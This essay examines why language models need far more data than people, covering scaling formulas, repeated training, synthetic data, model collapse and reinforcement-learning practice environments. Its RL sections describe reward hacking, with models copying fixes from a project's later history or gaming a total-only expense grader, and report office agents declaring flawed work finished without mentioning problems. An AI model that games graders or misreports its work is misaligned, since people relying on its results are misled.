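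One possible answer is that children get far more data than a count of words suggests. A child's optic nerves carry an estimated 2.4 quadrillion bits to the brain by the age of 12. A text dataset of 40 trillion tokens holds about 160 trillion bits, if each token carries about four. By this measure, the child receives 15 times as much data as a model trained on that dataset. However, much of the visual data is repetitive, and the evidence from blind people suggests that most of it isn't essential to intelligence.

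Evolution may also give people a head start. Patel argues that it can't have done the equivalent of pre-training, because the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes and the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. That shows people don't inherit a finished set of connections, but they could still inherit a good way of learning and a strong interest in the right things, such as faces and speech. Patel accepts something like this.

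Trained models can also learn quickly when they have the right background. A leading model can often use an unfamiliar notation correctly after seeing one example. But this is in-context learning, and Patel's examples are mostly about lasting skills, which developers have to train into the weights. Even that training sometimes takes very little data. For example, GPT-2 Small learned from about 30 sentences to handle "It's herself that Ann blamed."

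The critics' strongest claim is that a model with a similar upbringing would learn to drive about as quickly as a teenager. Nobody has shown this, and no existing system can spend the equivalent of 18 years watching videos, reading and playing games, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. Some critics think it would take only a larger model and a few known techniques, such as practice inside a learned simulator, while others think a major idea is missing. Developers have had little reason to find out, since for most of the past decade it was cheaper to collect more text than to make models learn more from each page.

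### How much data could a bigger model save?

Size is the easiest of these explanations to test, because researchers have measured how model size and data trade off. The human brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. One of the largest current models is rumoured to have about 10 trillion parameters. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, which is very uncertain, the brain is about 15 times bigger.

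The usual formula comes from work that DeepMind published in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The next term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the last is the extra loss from having too little text. Researchers get the constants by fitting the formula to many training runs. The Chinchilla values for a and b are about 0.34 and 0.28.

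Suppose a developer starts with a compute-optimal model. Training cost is roughly proportional to N × D, so making the model 1% bigger costs the same as adding 1% more text. At the best mix, both changes must reduce the loss by the same amount, or the developer could do better by shifting some of the budget from one to the other. A 1% increase in N cuts the parameter term by about a%, and a 1% increase in D cuts the data term by about b%. Therefore:

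a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

This makes the parameter term b/a, or 0.82, times as large as the data term, and the two together 1.82 times as large. Now give the model unlimited parameters. The parameter term falls to zero, so the data term can grow to 1.82 times its old size without changing the loss. The developer can then divide the amount of text by:

(1 + b/a)^(1/b) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to 10 and concludes that bigger models can't close the gap with people. The exact exponents matter little. If both were 0.34, the saving would be 7.7-fold.

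The starting point matters more, and Patel leaves it out. An overtrained model has too few parameters for its data, so it gains more from adding parameters. For a model overtrained tenfold, like Llama 3 70B, the same formula gives about a 34-fold reduction in data. Patel's conclusion still holds, because a 34th of DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens is almost a trillion, or nearly 5,000 times what a person encounters by adulthood.

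The formula assumes that the model sees fresh text and trains in the usual way, and it extrapolates from real models to an infinitely large one. The loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so it may be a poor measure of a particular skill.

The formula also treats the parameter and data terms as independent, so a shortage of text should raise loss by the same amount in small and large models. But Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that when models train repeatedly on a small dataset, the shortage raises loss more in larger models. Increasing model size alone would probably help less there than the formula suggests.

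None of this rules out a better way of learning, which would have a different curve, but it does mean that size explains only a small part of the difference in language learning. Size may explain more in driving, because the model has to run on a computer in the car. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters even when they are highly compressed. The brain has several thousand times as many synapses.

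### Learning more from the same text

The simplest way to learn more from a dataset is to train on it again. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text for up to about four passes works almost as well as using new text for each pass, but the benefit fades after that.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how well developers could train a language model with a fixed dataset and unlimited computing power. The question has practical importance because web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power spent on pre-training grows fourfold. The researchers limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text, about as much as Patel says a person encounters by adulthood.

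Ordinary methods soon stopped helping. After too many passes over its training text, the model overfitted, meaning it began to memorise that text and got worse at predicting new text. Bigger models overfitted too, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

Kim and colleagues then increased the weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero and makes memorisation harder. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With that change, loss kept falling as models got bigger, and the trend extrapolated to 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

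Training several models separately and averaging their predictions, a method called ensembling, worked better still. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the predicted limit for a single model of any size. This is probably because each model picks up on different patterns in the same text.

The researchers estimated that combining all these methods could match the best result of the ordinary approach with 5.17 times less data. This estimate assumes infinitely many infinitely large models, which nobody can build, but much of the benefit is available in practice. They trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the improvement. In a separate test on mathematical text, an ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens beat a model given ordinary training on all 73 billion.

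Two papers from June 2026 extended this work. Xu and colleagues kept the strong weight decay and also trained the model to predict the next token with some of the earlier ones hidden, which stops it from relying too much on memorised details. With 100 million tokens, this addition reduced the loss at every model size they tried. They estimate that it helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much data. The gain is modest, but it comes on top of a method that already avoids most overfitting.

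Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, found a way to build an ensemble with less compute. They saved copies of the model at intervals during two long training runs, instead of training each model from the beginning. They repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate (how much each step changes the weights) so that the copies would differ, and trained later copies partly to imitate the one before. Then they counted the more useful copies more heavily in the average.

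After up to 960 passes over 100 million tokens, the result was about 12.9 times as data-efficient as the plain model in Slowrun, a challenge to learn as much as possible from that amount of text. This figure isn't directly comparable to 5.17 because the two studies started from different baselines. Against the Slowrun baseline, an ordinary ensemble of eight models already reached about 10, so the new techniques improved on that by less than a third. The best version also needs to run 128 copies for every prediction, although 16 worked nearly as well.

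These methods help a lot when a hospital or a small language community has only 100 million tokens of text, but the resulting models still learn far less efficiently than people do. After 960 passes through its training text, Mandal and colleagues' system answered 49% of the questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science on which guessing would get about 25%. An adult who has met twice as many words would do much better. All these experiments used small models and a few hundred million tokens, so expecting the same savings at 30 trillion tokens is an extrapolation.

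Learning grammar seems to take much less data than learning science. In the BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, entrants train models on no more than 100 million words, about as many as a child has encountered by the age of 13. Many entrants tried putting easy text before hard text, as a school curriculum does, but this rarely helped much. On the competition's language tests, which include the grammar test BLiMP, the best design in the first year beat models trained on trillions of words. A child-sized dataset may therefore be enough for learning most of English grammar, though a model still can't learn facts that the dataset doesn't contain.

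### Better data or better models?

A shortage of text would be a bigger threat if most past progress came from better data than if it came from better designs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of what researchers had called algorithmic progress may have been improvement in data quality, and that a few inventions that work best at large scale may account for much of the rest.

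An experiment in 2026 compared data and design directly. Researchers trained small models with every combination of seven publicly documented recipes for building and training models, one for each year from 2019 to 2025, and seven public datasets from the same years. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, with about 9 billion tokens, to the much larger and more carefully filtered UltraFineWeb. The researchers tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

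At the largest training budget, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one improved results as much as using 12 times the computing power. Switching recipes was equivalent to using 3.7 times the computing power. The two improvements were mostly independent, so each helped without the other. But the Pile did worse than the older OpenWebText, perhaps because its scientific papers and legal opinions were little help on these tests.

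*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed individual inventions from a small model, retrained it, and found that most had improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. They could account for a 3,360-fold gain, and two changes made up 88% of it, measured on a logarithmic scale.

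The bigger of those changes was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 8-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one in the team's experiments, and they extrapolated it to several hundredfold at 2023 budgets. The other change was the Chinchilla finding, which led developers to train smaller models on more text, so one of the two most important algorithmic advances was a decision to use more data.

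The two studies agree more than their main findings suggest. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, and the 2026 experiment used the best balance of size and data for every combination, so its results couldn't show the effect of either big change. Both studies found that the other changes to model design since GPT-2 were fairly minor, at least in small models.

Gundlach and colleagues judged from earlier studies that better data selection gives at most a threefold gain, and thought the evidence too uncertain to include in their total. The 2026 experiment measured a 12-fold gain. Some of the difference probably comes from the choice of test. Filters that favour clear, educational prose will help most on questions that look like school exams, so other tests could have given a very different number.

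Both also relied on small models, which probably makes data look more important relative to design. Bad text harms a small model more than a large one because the small model has less capacity to spare. Many advances in design matter only at large scale, where they stop a long training run from failing or let it use more chips, and small experiments can't measure those benefits.

Open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, which Patel takes as further evidence that data matters most. Patel argues that developers of open models catch up by training on the closed models' answers, since a company's training methods are much harder to copy. That may be partly true, but methods also spread through published research and staff who change jobs.

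Most of the datasets in the 2026 experiment were selections from Common Crawl. The gains came from choosing better pages from roughly the same web, which can only help up to a point.

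## Can models write their own training data?

After choosing the best pages on the web, developers can still generate more text with a model, but that text may only repeat what the model has already learned, or be made up. If a model that has never encountered the ExpenseFlow portal writes a thousand guides to it, the guides will give a made-up location for the upload button, and another model trained on them will look for the button there. Generated text is useful only if it contains information that the model being trained lacks, or presents familiar information in a form that is easier to learn.

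### Where the new information comes from

The simplest method is rewriting. A developer gives a model an existing document, such as an encyclopedia article, and asks for a summary, a dialogue or a set of questions and answers. The facts come from the document, though the model may add errors. A rewrite may still teach those facts better than the original. Models often fail to recall facts they have stored, and a rewrite can give them practice by asking about the same fact in several ways.

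In distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) answers questions and a weaker one (the student) trains on the answers. The new information comes from what the teacher learned in its own training. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that teacher-written text can be up to seven times as effective as real text, but that the student's progress soon levels off near the teacher's performance.

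A developer can also have a model attempt each problem many times, keep the answers that pass an automatic check, and train on those. The check supplies the new information. If an attempt has probability p of passing, learning that it passed provides log₂(1/p) bits, so a model that solves a problem once in 16 attempts gets 4 bits from each success. Problems the model always solves provide no information, and problems it never solves produce no answers to train on. The next section covers scored practice, which depends on the same kind of signal.

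Finally, a program can generate abstract patterns with no human content. At best, a model can learn general habits from them, such as looking back through a sequence for the rule behind it, but it can't learn any facts about the world.

### Learning from related documents

Ordinary pre-training treats each document separately, although many are related, like a research paper and the code that implements it. Yang and colleagues tried to use these relationships without a stronger teacher model.

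The researchers first trained a model on a fixed dataset and used software to find pairs of documents on similar subjects. Next, they trained the model to write the second document of each pair from the first. They then gave this model documents from the dataset, had it generate related ones, and trained a fresh model on the real and generated text together.

In the smaller of two tests, each fresh model had 3 billion parameters and the dataset held 10 billion tokens. The researchers compared three ways to fill a training run of 200 billion tokens. One model trained on the real text 20 times. Another trained on it 12.5 times, along with 75 billion generated tokens. A third trained on 200 billion tokens of real text without repetition. The larger test used the same design with five times as much real text and five times as many training tokens. The table gives average accuracy on six question-answering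 tests.

| Training data | Smaller test | Larger test |
|---|---|---|
| Real text, repeated | 47.7% | 55.4% |
| Real text plus generated text | 50.0% | 56.2% |
| Much more real text | 53.2% | 57.1% |

In both tests, the generated text brought a little under half the benefit of having much more real text. The result from the larger test overstates the benefit, because the researchers had only 482 billion tokens for the third model, less than ten times the original 50 billion. The generated text also barely helped the larger model predict unseen web pages. It lowered perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about each token, by 0.02, compared with 0.12 for the additional real text. The comparison also leaves out the computation needed to train the writer and generate the documents.

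Yang and colleagues suggest that the writer learns to identify the idea that two documents share. In their notation, d₁ is the original document, d₂ is the new one and c is a possible shared concept:

P(d₂ | d₁) = Σ P(d₂ | c) × P(c | d₁), summed over all concepts c

The writer has to judge which concepts the original is probably based on, then write something that fits them. This is a plausible explanation for where the extra information comes from, but the accuracy results don't test that explanation directly.

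The writer also introduced mistakes. In one real document, a customer complains that the staff at Café Lestat in San Diego can't make excellent espresso. One generated version describes the café as a stand-out with amazing baristas. Automated checks found factual errors in 15.1% of the generated documents in the smaller test and 8.7% in the larger one, compared with 1.8% of real documents. Training on the generated text still improved accuracy despite these errors.

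### Growing a dataset from Wikipedia

SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens in eight languages, relies on both rewriting and distillation. The company PleIAs and its academic partners generated it mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and describe it in *It's All Training* (2026).

The team had a leading model produce sample questions and worked answers, then used these to train two smaller models, one to write questions and one to answer them. The question-writing model went through every passage 100 times. When the team simply asked one large model for questions, its phrasing became repetitive, so they had a program randomly choose features such as the difficulty, style and imagined user. The answering model received each question with the original passage and a related one, then wrote out its reasoning and a reply. In a fifth of the examples, the right response was to refuse, correct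 the question or express doubt, so that a student model wouldn't learn that every question has a confident answer.

To test the data, the team trained three models with the same design and 600 million parameters, one on SYNTH, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs. The Wikipedia and PDF models couldn't give valid multiple-choice answers at first, so the team trained them on another 100 million tokens of conversations and exam questions. The SYNTH model still scored 16–17 percentage points higher on multiple-choice tests and 11–14 points higher on open-ended ones.

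Some of that advantage probably comes from the SYNTH model's practice at answering questions throughout its training. The worked reasoning also contributed. When the team removed it and retrained the model, accuracy on open-ended tests fell from 24.3% to 22.0%, while recall of facts hardly changed. The passages seem to have supplied most of the facts, and the leading model's worked examples some of the skill in using them.

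SYNTH models came close to the performance of Qwen3-0.6B, a model of similar size, after training on far fewer tokens. But that count excludes all the human text used to train the models that wrote SYNTH. The method reduces the training needed for another small model once a strong one exists. It doesn't show that 58,698 articles contain enough information to build a capable model from scratch.

The choice of articles also limited coverage. SYNTH models did much worse than Qwen on some tests where broad knowledge of the web helps. Microsoft's earlier Phi-1.5, trained largely on synthetic textbooks, matched much larger models on tests, but Microsoft added selected web pages back into the training data for later Phi models. Forethought observes that purely synthetic data often does worse than a mixture that includes some human writing.

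### Patterns with no human content

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each of which changes in steps according to the states of its neighbours. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used these grids to generate data for the first stage of training language models in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*.

Each grid was 12 by 12 cells, and each cell could be in one of ten states. A small neural network, given new random weights for each sequence, served as the rule for updating the cells. The researchers converted each block of four cells into a token and laid out the successive grids as one long sequence. They discarded sequences that a file-compression program could shrink to half their size or less, because these were too predictable. To predict the next token in the remaining sequences, a model had to work out the hidden rule from the earlier steps.

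Lee and colleagues argue that a model can learn from sequences generated entirely by a short program and some random numbers, even though in classical information theory the sequences contain nothing beyond those ingredients. They point out that the theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. A real model can't calculate everything that follows from a rule, so it has to find useful regularities, and the ability to find them might carry over to language.

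Their results supported this at first. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 164 million automaton tokens and then on 9 billion tokens of web text. Its perplexity was 13.82, compared with 14.66 for a model trained only on the web text. Starting with 164 million tokens of ordinary text instead gave no benefit. The effect on reasoning was smaller, with accuracy on school mathematics rising from 36.6% to 37.9% when the model had 32 attempts per problem.

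In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of the experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and found a similar improvement of 5.4%. Then they changed only the spread of the random numbers that represent each token when training begins. This improved the ordinary model by 9.0%, and the automaton data no longer made a measurable difference. Lee and colleagues had shown that two other ways of choosing the starting weights couldn't match their method, but they hadn't tried this simpler change.

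Stern and colleagues also tested whether training on artificial patterns is a good use of computing power, using cellular automata, nested brackets and a third artificial language. With a fixed computing budget, none of them improved the prediction of real text more than real text did, even when the model had only 100 million tokens of real text and had to read them repeatedly. The automata and brackets did help when the researchers added them on top of training on 50 or 100 million tokens of real text, but the benefit was gone by a billion tokens.

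The models in these tests forgot the patterns soon after they began training on language. Mixing the patterns in throughout training prevented this but didn't clearly improve the models' language.

Lee and colleagues tested models of up to 3 billion parameters and found larger gains at that size on one dataset. Stern and colleagues tested only models below a billion parameters, but they saw no sign that the patterns would become more useful with scale. Their comparison is fairer because they also tuned the ordinary model carefully. For now, artificial patterns look worthwhile only for a developer who has spare computing power but very little real text.

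### When a few hundred examples are enough

Generated data can be far more useful when a model has one narrow job. In *Mobile AI Factory*, Li, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) built small models to run on phones and tested what happened when real examples were scarce.

One spam detection experiment used only 100 real messages. A model with 360 million parameters trained on them scored 0.637 out of 1 on a measure that combines how much spam the model catches with how often its warnings are right. A teacher model with 35 billion parameters then wrote new messages aimed at the small model's most common mistakes. Adding 362 generated examples raised the score to 0.935. The same small model had scored 0.944 when trained on 4,045 examples, most of them real.

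The 100 real messages must already have contained most of the necessary information, because models with 800 million parameters or more reached about the same level without generated data. The smaller model needed more examples to learn the same thing. It scored higher than its teacher model, which had scored 0.864 without any training for the task. The 0.935 figure may be slightly high, since the researchers ran the experiment only once and used the same test messages to guide their choices.

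They repeated the experiment with a model that sorts requests to an assistant into 151 types, starting from one real example of each. Without generated examples, the best score at any model size was 0.889. With them, it was 0.910, a gain not much larger than the 0.015 by which identical runs can differ. Thousands of real examples brought the score to 0.937. A single request can't show all the ways people ask for the same thing, and the teacher's generated examples supplied only some of the missing ones.

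Li and colleagues then tried other tasks with only 100 real examples each. Of the nine tasks, including spam and requests, four had scores at least 97% as high as those reached with thousands of real examples. Scores fell most on two tasks that involve picking out names, such as those of drugs and diseases in medical text. Only 3% and 24% of the generated examples for these two tasks passed the quality checks, compared with over 60% for every other task. A developer can measure this pass rate with little effort before relying on generated data.

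A high pass rate doesn't guarantee that the generated examples will help, though. In an emotion recognition task, 99% of them passed, but the score still fell by 16%. The model had to distinguish 28 emotions and had fewer than four real examples of each. A check that almost every example passes also adds very little information, about 0.01 bits per example by the formula above.

### Model collapse

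Good generated text can still differ from real language in ways that are easy to miss. Bunzeck and Padovani (2026), in *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible*, compared real conversations with ones GPT-4 had written for children of different ages. The variety of words was similar, but 31–46% of real utterances were fragments, such as hesitations and unfinished sentences, compared with under 5% of generated utterances for every age group except two-year-olds. In earlier work, some models trained on this tidier text did better on language tests than models trained on real conversations, but it would be a poor source for learning how people actually talk.

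Such omissions can build up if models keep training on one another's output. Suppose a developer has 100 expense claims, one of which involves two currencies. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new claims, each with a 1% chance of involving two currencies. The chance that none does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each later model trains only on the 100 claims written by the model before it, a type of claim that disappears can't come back. After five rounds, the chance that two-currency claims have disappeared is about 73%.

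The shares of common types also drift. In this example, the probability that two randomly chosen claims are of different types falls by an average of 1% per round, so one type eventually takes over. Random sampling causes this loss even when no model makes a mistake. Real models also make mistakes, which the next model learns.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues showed this process in language models in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Rare material disappeared first, and output quality declined later. The damage was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original data in each round.

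Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024 that the usual demonstration is unrealistic, because developers don't normally throw away their real data. If a developer keeps the original 100 claims and adds 100 new ones in each round, generated from everything collected so far, the two-currency claim always survives. Each new batch also has less influence than the one before, making up half of the collection in the first round, a third in the second and a quarter in the third. The variance each batch adds to the proportions shrinks roughly in line with 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, a series whose sum stays below 0.65 however long it continues.

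For a simple statistical model, one can prove that the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds when each round of data replaces the last, but never exceeds 1.65 times its starting value when the data accumulates. Experiments with small language models and with image and molecule generators showed the same contrast.

Some researchers still worry about collapse. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes it as a problem that persists in larger models and can result from even a small share of synthetic data. Researchers disagree partly about what counts as collapse. Dohmatob and colleagues, who have argued mathematically for the pessimistic view, include cases where a model stops improving as its dataset grows. That could happen even when keeping the real data prevents the model from getting steadily worse.

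*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* also gives a theoretical reason for optimism. It predicts that a series of learners can settle on a stable, well-organised dataset when each trains on the previous learner's output. The networks in the theory are much simpler than language models.

Keeping the original data is an easy way to guard against the worst outcome, and there is good evidence for doing so. It won't help with cases that were never in the original data. Yang's method and SYNTH both tie their generated text to real documents, but neither team repeated the process over many generations, so their success is only weak evidence about the long-term risk.

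### Better than the best human examples

Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for roughly the best data that developers can readily get from human experts or from things that experts have built, such as complex software. Filtering web pages and paying for expert demonstrations both bring a dataset closer to this ceiling. To go beyond it, a model has to produce examples better than any it has seen.

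A model can write its own training data by working on each example for much longer than usual. It could draft a solution, look for errors, try alternatives and keep the best version. A new model trained on these solutions may learn to produce equally good ones more quickly, and can then repeat the process from a higher starting point. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification. It takes a lot of computing power, and it fails if the extra work doesn't improve the solutions or if nobody can tell which solutions are better.

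Some problems are much easier to create than to solve. Differentiating a complicated function is mechanical, but recovering the function from its derivative can be very hard. A program can therefore differentiate millions of functions and use the results as integration problems with known answers, including some problems that most mathematicians couldn't solve. Li and colleagues found the same effect in a more everyday task. Their teacher model scored 0.02 at converting spoken-style requests into a strict nested format, yet 90% of the training examples it wrote passed the format check, and those examples helped the small model improve.

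In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can also identify a good answer that no person has written before. A proof checker applies the same rules to a student's proof and to one that goes beyond existing work. A program can pass every test and still be badly designed, but these checks let a model learn from something other than human examples.

Many other skills have no such check. A program can confirm that the amounts on an expense claim add up, but not that the employee's explanation is honest or that a chart is easy to read. A developer can ask a model to grade these things, but the grader's preferences then become part of the training data. If it gives cluttered charts high scores, the model trained on its grades will learn to make them. Human experts can sometimes recognise work that is better than they could produce themselves, but they are slow and expensive, and they can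 miss mistakes in a convincing answer.

Models understand established techniques partly because people have written many tutorials, discussions and examples about them, but a technique that an AI system has just invented has none of this material. Forethought doubts that a few AI-written papers would be enough to teach models the technique, because current models need to see an idea in many different contexts. The system would have to generate the missing tutorials and examples, which is possible but would take a lot of resources.

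Forethought concludes that progress above the ceiling will be harder but won't stop. It adds that data in many areas is already close to the ceiling, so if progress there hasn't slowed, the difficulty may be small. This argument is reasonable for programming, where developers can run the code and test it. It is much weaker for research judgement or visual taste, because developers still have no dependable way to tell which generated examples are better than the human ones.

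## Can practice in simulated tasks replace human examples?

A model can learn a task without human examples if it can attempt the task many times and something scores the attempts. In mathematics and programming, where a program can do the scoring, such practice has produced large gains. In office work, someone first has to build a practice environment and a reliable way to score the results. The model also has to be able to succeed occasionally before the practice begins.

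### Learning from the difference between attempts

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a common form of RLVR called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and a check scores each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the better attempts and less likely to write what it wrote in the worse ones. The size of the change depends on a number called the advantage:

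advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

PPO, an earlier method, trains a second model of about the same size to estimate how well an attempt should score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves a lot of memory and computing power.

Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at one expense claim, the same number DeepSeekMath used for each maths question. A correct claim scores 1 and anything else scores 0. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is about 7.9 and each failure's is about −0.13, so training pushes the model strongly towards the attempt that worked. If half the attempts succeed, the advantages are 1 and −1. But if all 64 fail or all 64 succeed, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

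A model has to succeed sometimes before GRPO can help it improve. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of 64 attempts contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴.

| Success rate per attempt | Groups with at least one success | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 10 |
| 1% | 47% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 10,000 |

Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) guesses that one long attempt at a software engineering task costs $0.10 to $1 in computing power. At that price, each success would cost $1,000 to $10,000 for a model that succeeds 0.01% of the time, and that success might be a fluke.

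Partial credit can help, because the scores then differ even when no attempt fully succeeds. A grader could give some points for finding the right receipts. But the model may learn to collect those points without ever submitting the claim.

### What a practice environment costs

In January 2026, Epoch AI published the results of Barber and Denain's interviews with 18 people at AI labs and at companies that build RL environments. An environment is often a working copy of a website or program. In a copy of Excel, for example, a task might be to make a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader would compare the result with a reference solution. One copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks, but coding environments often have only one each because a code project is fairly easy to set up.

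Maths and coding tasks came first, but the interviewees expected rapid growth in office tasks, including expense reports. A basic copy of a website cost about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack could cost about $300,000. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. Buyers paid four or five times as much for exclusive use of a task or environment.

At those prices, a copy of the ExpenseFlow portal with 500 tasks would cost between $120,000 and $1.3 million. If only forty people use the portal, that is at least $3,000 per person, and they would probably do better to keep filing their own claims. A lab with millions of customers could easily afford it if practice on one portal also helps with others. Barber and Denain cite a 2025 news report that Anthropic was considering a budget of more than $1 billion for environments in one year.

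Cheap tasks can cost more than they save. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing power for each task during training, so a broken $200 task could waste computing power worth twelve times its price.

The interviewees worried most about reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task. If a coding environment includes the project's later history, a model can find the real fix there and copy it. The copied fix earns a high score, so training with GRPO makes copying more likely. Similarly, if a grader for an expense task checked only the total, a model could pass by entering the whole amount on one line with no receipts. Models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, but builders still needed many rounds of testing to make a grader reliable.

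Tasks also have to be the right difficulty. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. If the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, so the builder needs another person to solve it without seeing the answer. One interviewee still wanted to include some tasks with a zero success rate, because they can become solvable after the model has practised easier ones.

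Builders struggled to produce more tasks without lowering their quality. They could find experts, but had trouble managing them, checking their work and making sure they weren't just using a language model. One lab researcher complained that many copies of websites were full of bugs and useless for training. Some interviewees sell environments and had a reason to stress how hard good ones are to make, but the history of public coding tasks supports their claim.

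### Work that nobody recorded

Pre-training used text that people had already published for other reasons. Hall (2026) argues in *There is no posttraining data commons* that reinforcement learning has no equivalent source, because it needs tasks and people mostly leave behind documents. A usable task has a starting state that can be restored, a goal, a set of tools and a grader. A finished expense claim, for example, provides little of this. It doesn't show what was in the employee's inbox at the start, which receipts were missing, or what the employee tried before finding the right form.

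Software is the main exception, because programmers save old versions of their code, describe the problems they are fixing and write automatic tests. But very little of this material becomes usable tasks. SWE-bench, a well-known coding test, started from about 90,000 proposed changes to 12 Python projects. Only about one in eight had been accepted, was linked to a description of the problem and came with a changed test. About 80% of those could not be made to run, which left 2,294 tasks. OpenAI later hired 93 programmers to review 1,699 of these tasks, and they flagged more than two-thirds for removal. By that standard, fewer than 1% of the original changes became good tasks.

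Hall's title is slightly too strong, because public collections of tasks do exist. But Lyu, Wang and colleagues found in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) that open datasets for training agents consist mostly of web searches and maths problems. Hall's argument seems right for office work, where the missing information was usually never written down.

Developers pay people to do the work again and record each step, as OpenAI reportedly did with former investment bankers. These demonstrations are useful when no reliable grader exists, because a model can train on a single good one, while GRPO needs a group of attempts with different scores.

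Human examples can also make practice possible. If a few demonstrations raised a model's success rate from 0.1% to 3%, its chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts would rise from 6% to 86%. Once the model succeeds, developers can use its best attempts as demonstrations for later models, so they may need human examples only at the start.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined worked examples with practice in five small models. They gave each model up to 256 attempts at each maths problem to find those it rarely or never solved. A teacher model then wrote worked solutions to 20 of these, and the small model trained on them before practising with GRPO. After three rounds, the share of test problems the models could solve within 256 attempts had risen by an average of 9.8 percentage points. With ordinary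 GRPO alone, it fell by 0.5 points. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained only on the worked solutions, so some of the gain may have come from the teacher rather than the practice.

### Checking an answer is not enough

Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) that practice tasks must have checkable results and also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt them at once from exactly the same starting point. A thousand agents can work on identical copies of a coding project, but they can't practise buying the same item on Amazon because the company would detect and block them.

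This follows from how GRPO compares attempts. If every attempt starts in the same situation, a higher score probably reflects something the model did differently. To compare 64 attempts at building a business, a developer would need 64 businesses and several years. The businesses would also have different customers and competitors, so the most successful one might just have been lucky. Patel gives court cases and elections as further examples, and thinks models will have to learn such skills from small amounts of real experience after release.

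In June 2026, Patel's main evidence was that computer use had improved much more slowly than mathematics, although both are easy to check. Progress in mathematics has since become even faster. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had answered nearly every question in the hardest tier of FrontierMath and had helped to solve long-standing open problems. By December, 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been resolved in six months, according to the LessWrong writer djbinder's count in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026).

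Computer use has also improved a lot since June. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The models saw only screenshots and could only click and type, and a program checked the files they saved. The best three scored 98%, and most of the points they lost were on two tasks that involve following a drawn line. OpenAI reports that on the longer tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

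The remaining mistakes in the Office tasks came mainly from misreading the screen, and the models rarely noticed them. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the model reported that the work was done and mentioned no problem. An employee who relied on such a report could easily submit a claim with the wrong amount. The best models scored 2–3 points higher, at a third to a half of the cost, when they could edit the files with code instead of working in a browser.

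These results are consistent with Patel's expectation that computer use would improve quickly once developers had good copies of common applications. Office files are easy to copy and reset, so it makes sense that they came before long tasks in which new emails arrive and details change. But the companies haven't published how they trained these models, and longer tasks are also harder for other reasons. Patel also points out that pre-training includes much less good visual data than text, and that an hour of video takes about a million tokens. Any of these differences could have slowed progress in computer use.

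The mathematics results also complicate Patel's argument. Open problems have no known answers to practise against, so whatever a model learned must have come from other problems. If practice carries over that well, a model may be able to learn a skill it can't practise repeatedly, as long as it can practise similar ones.

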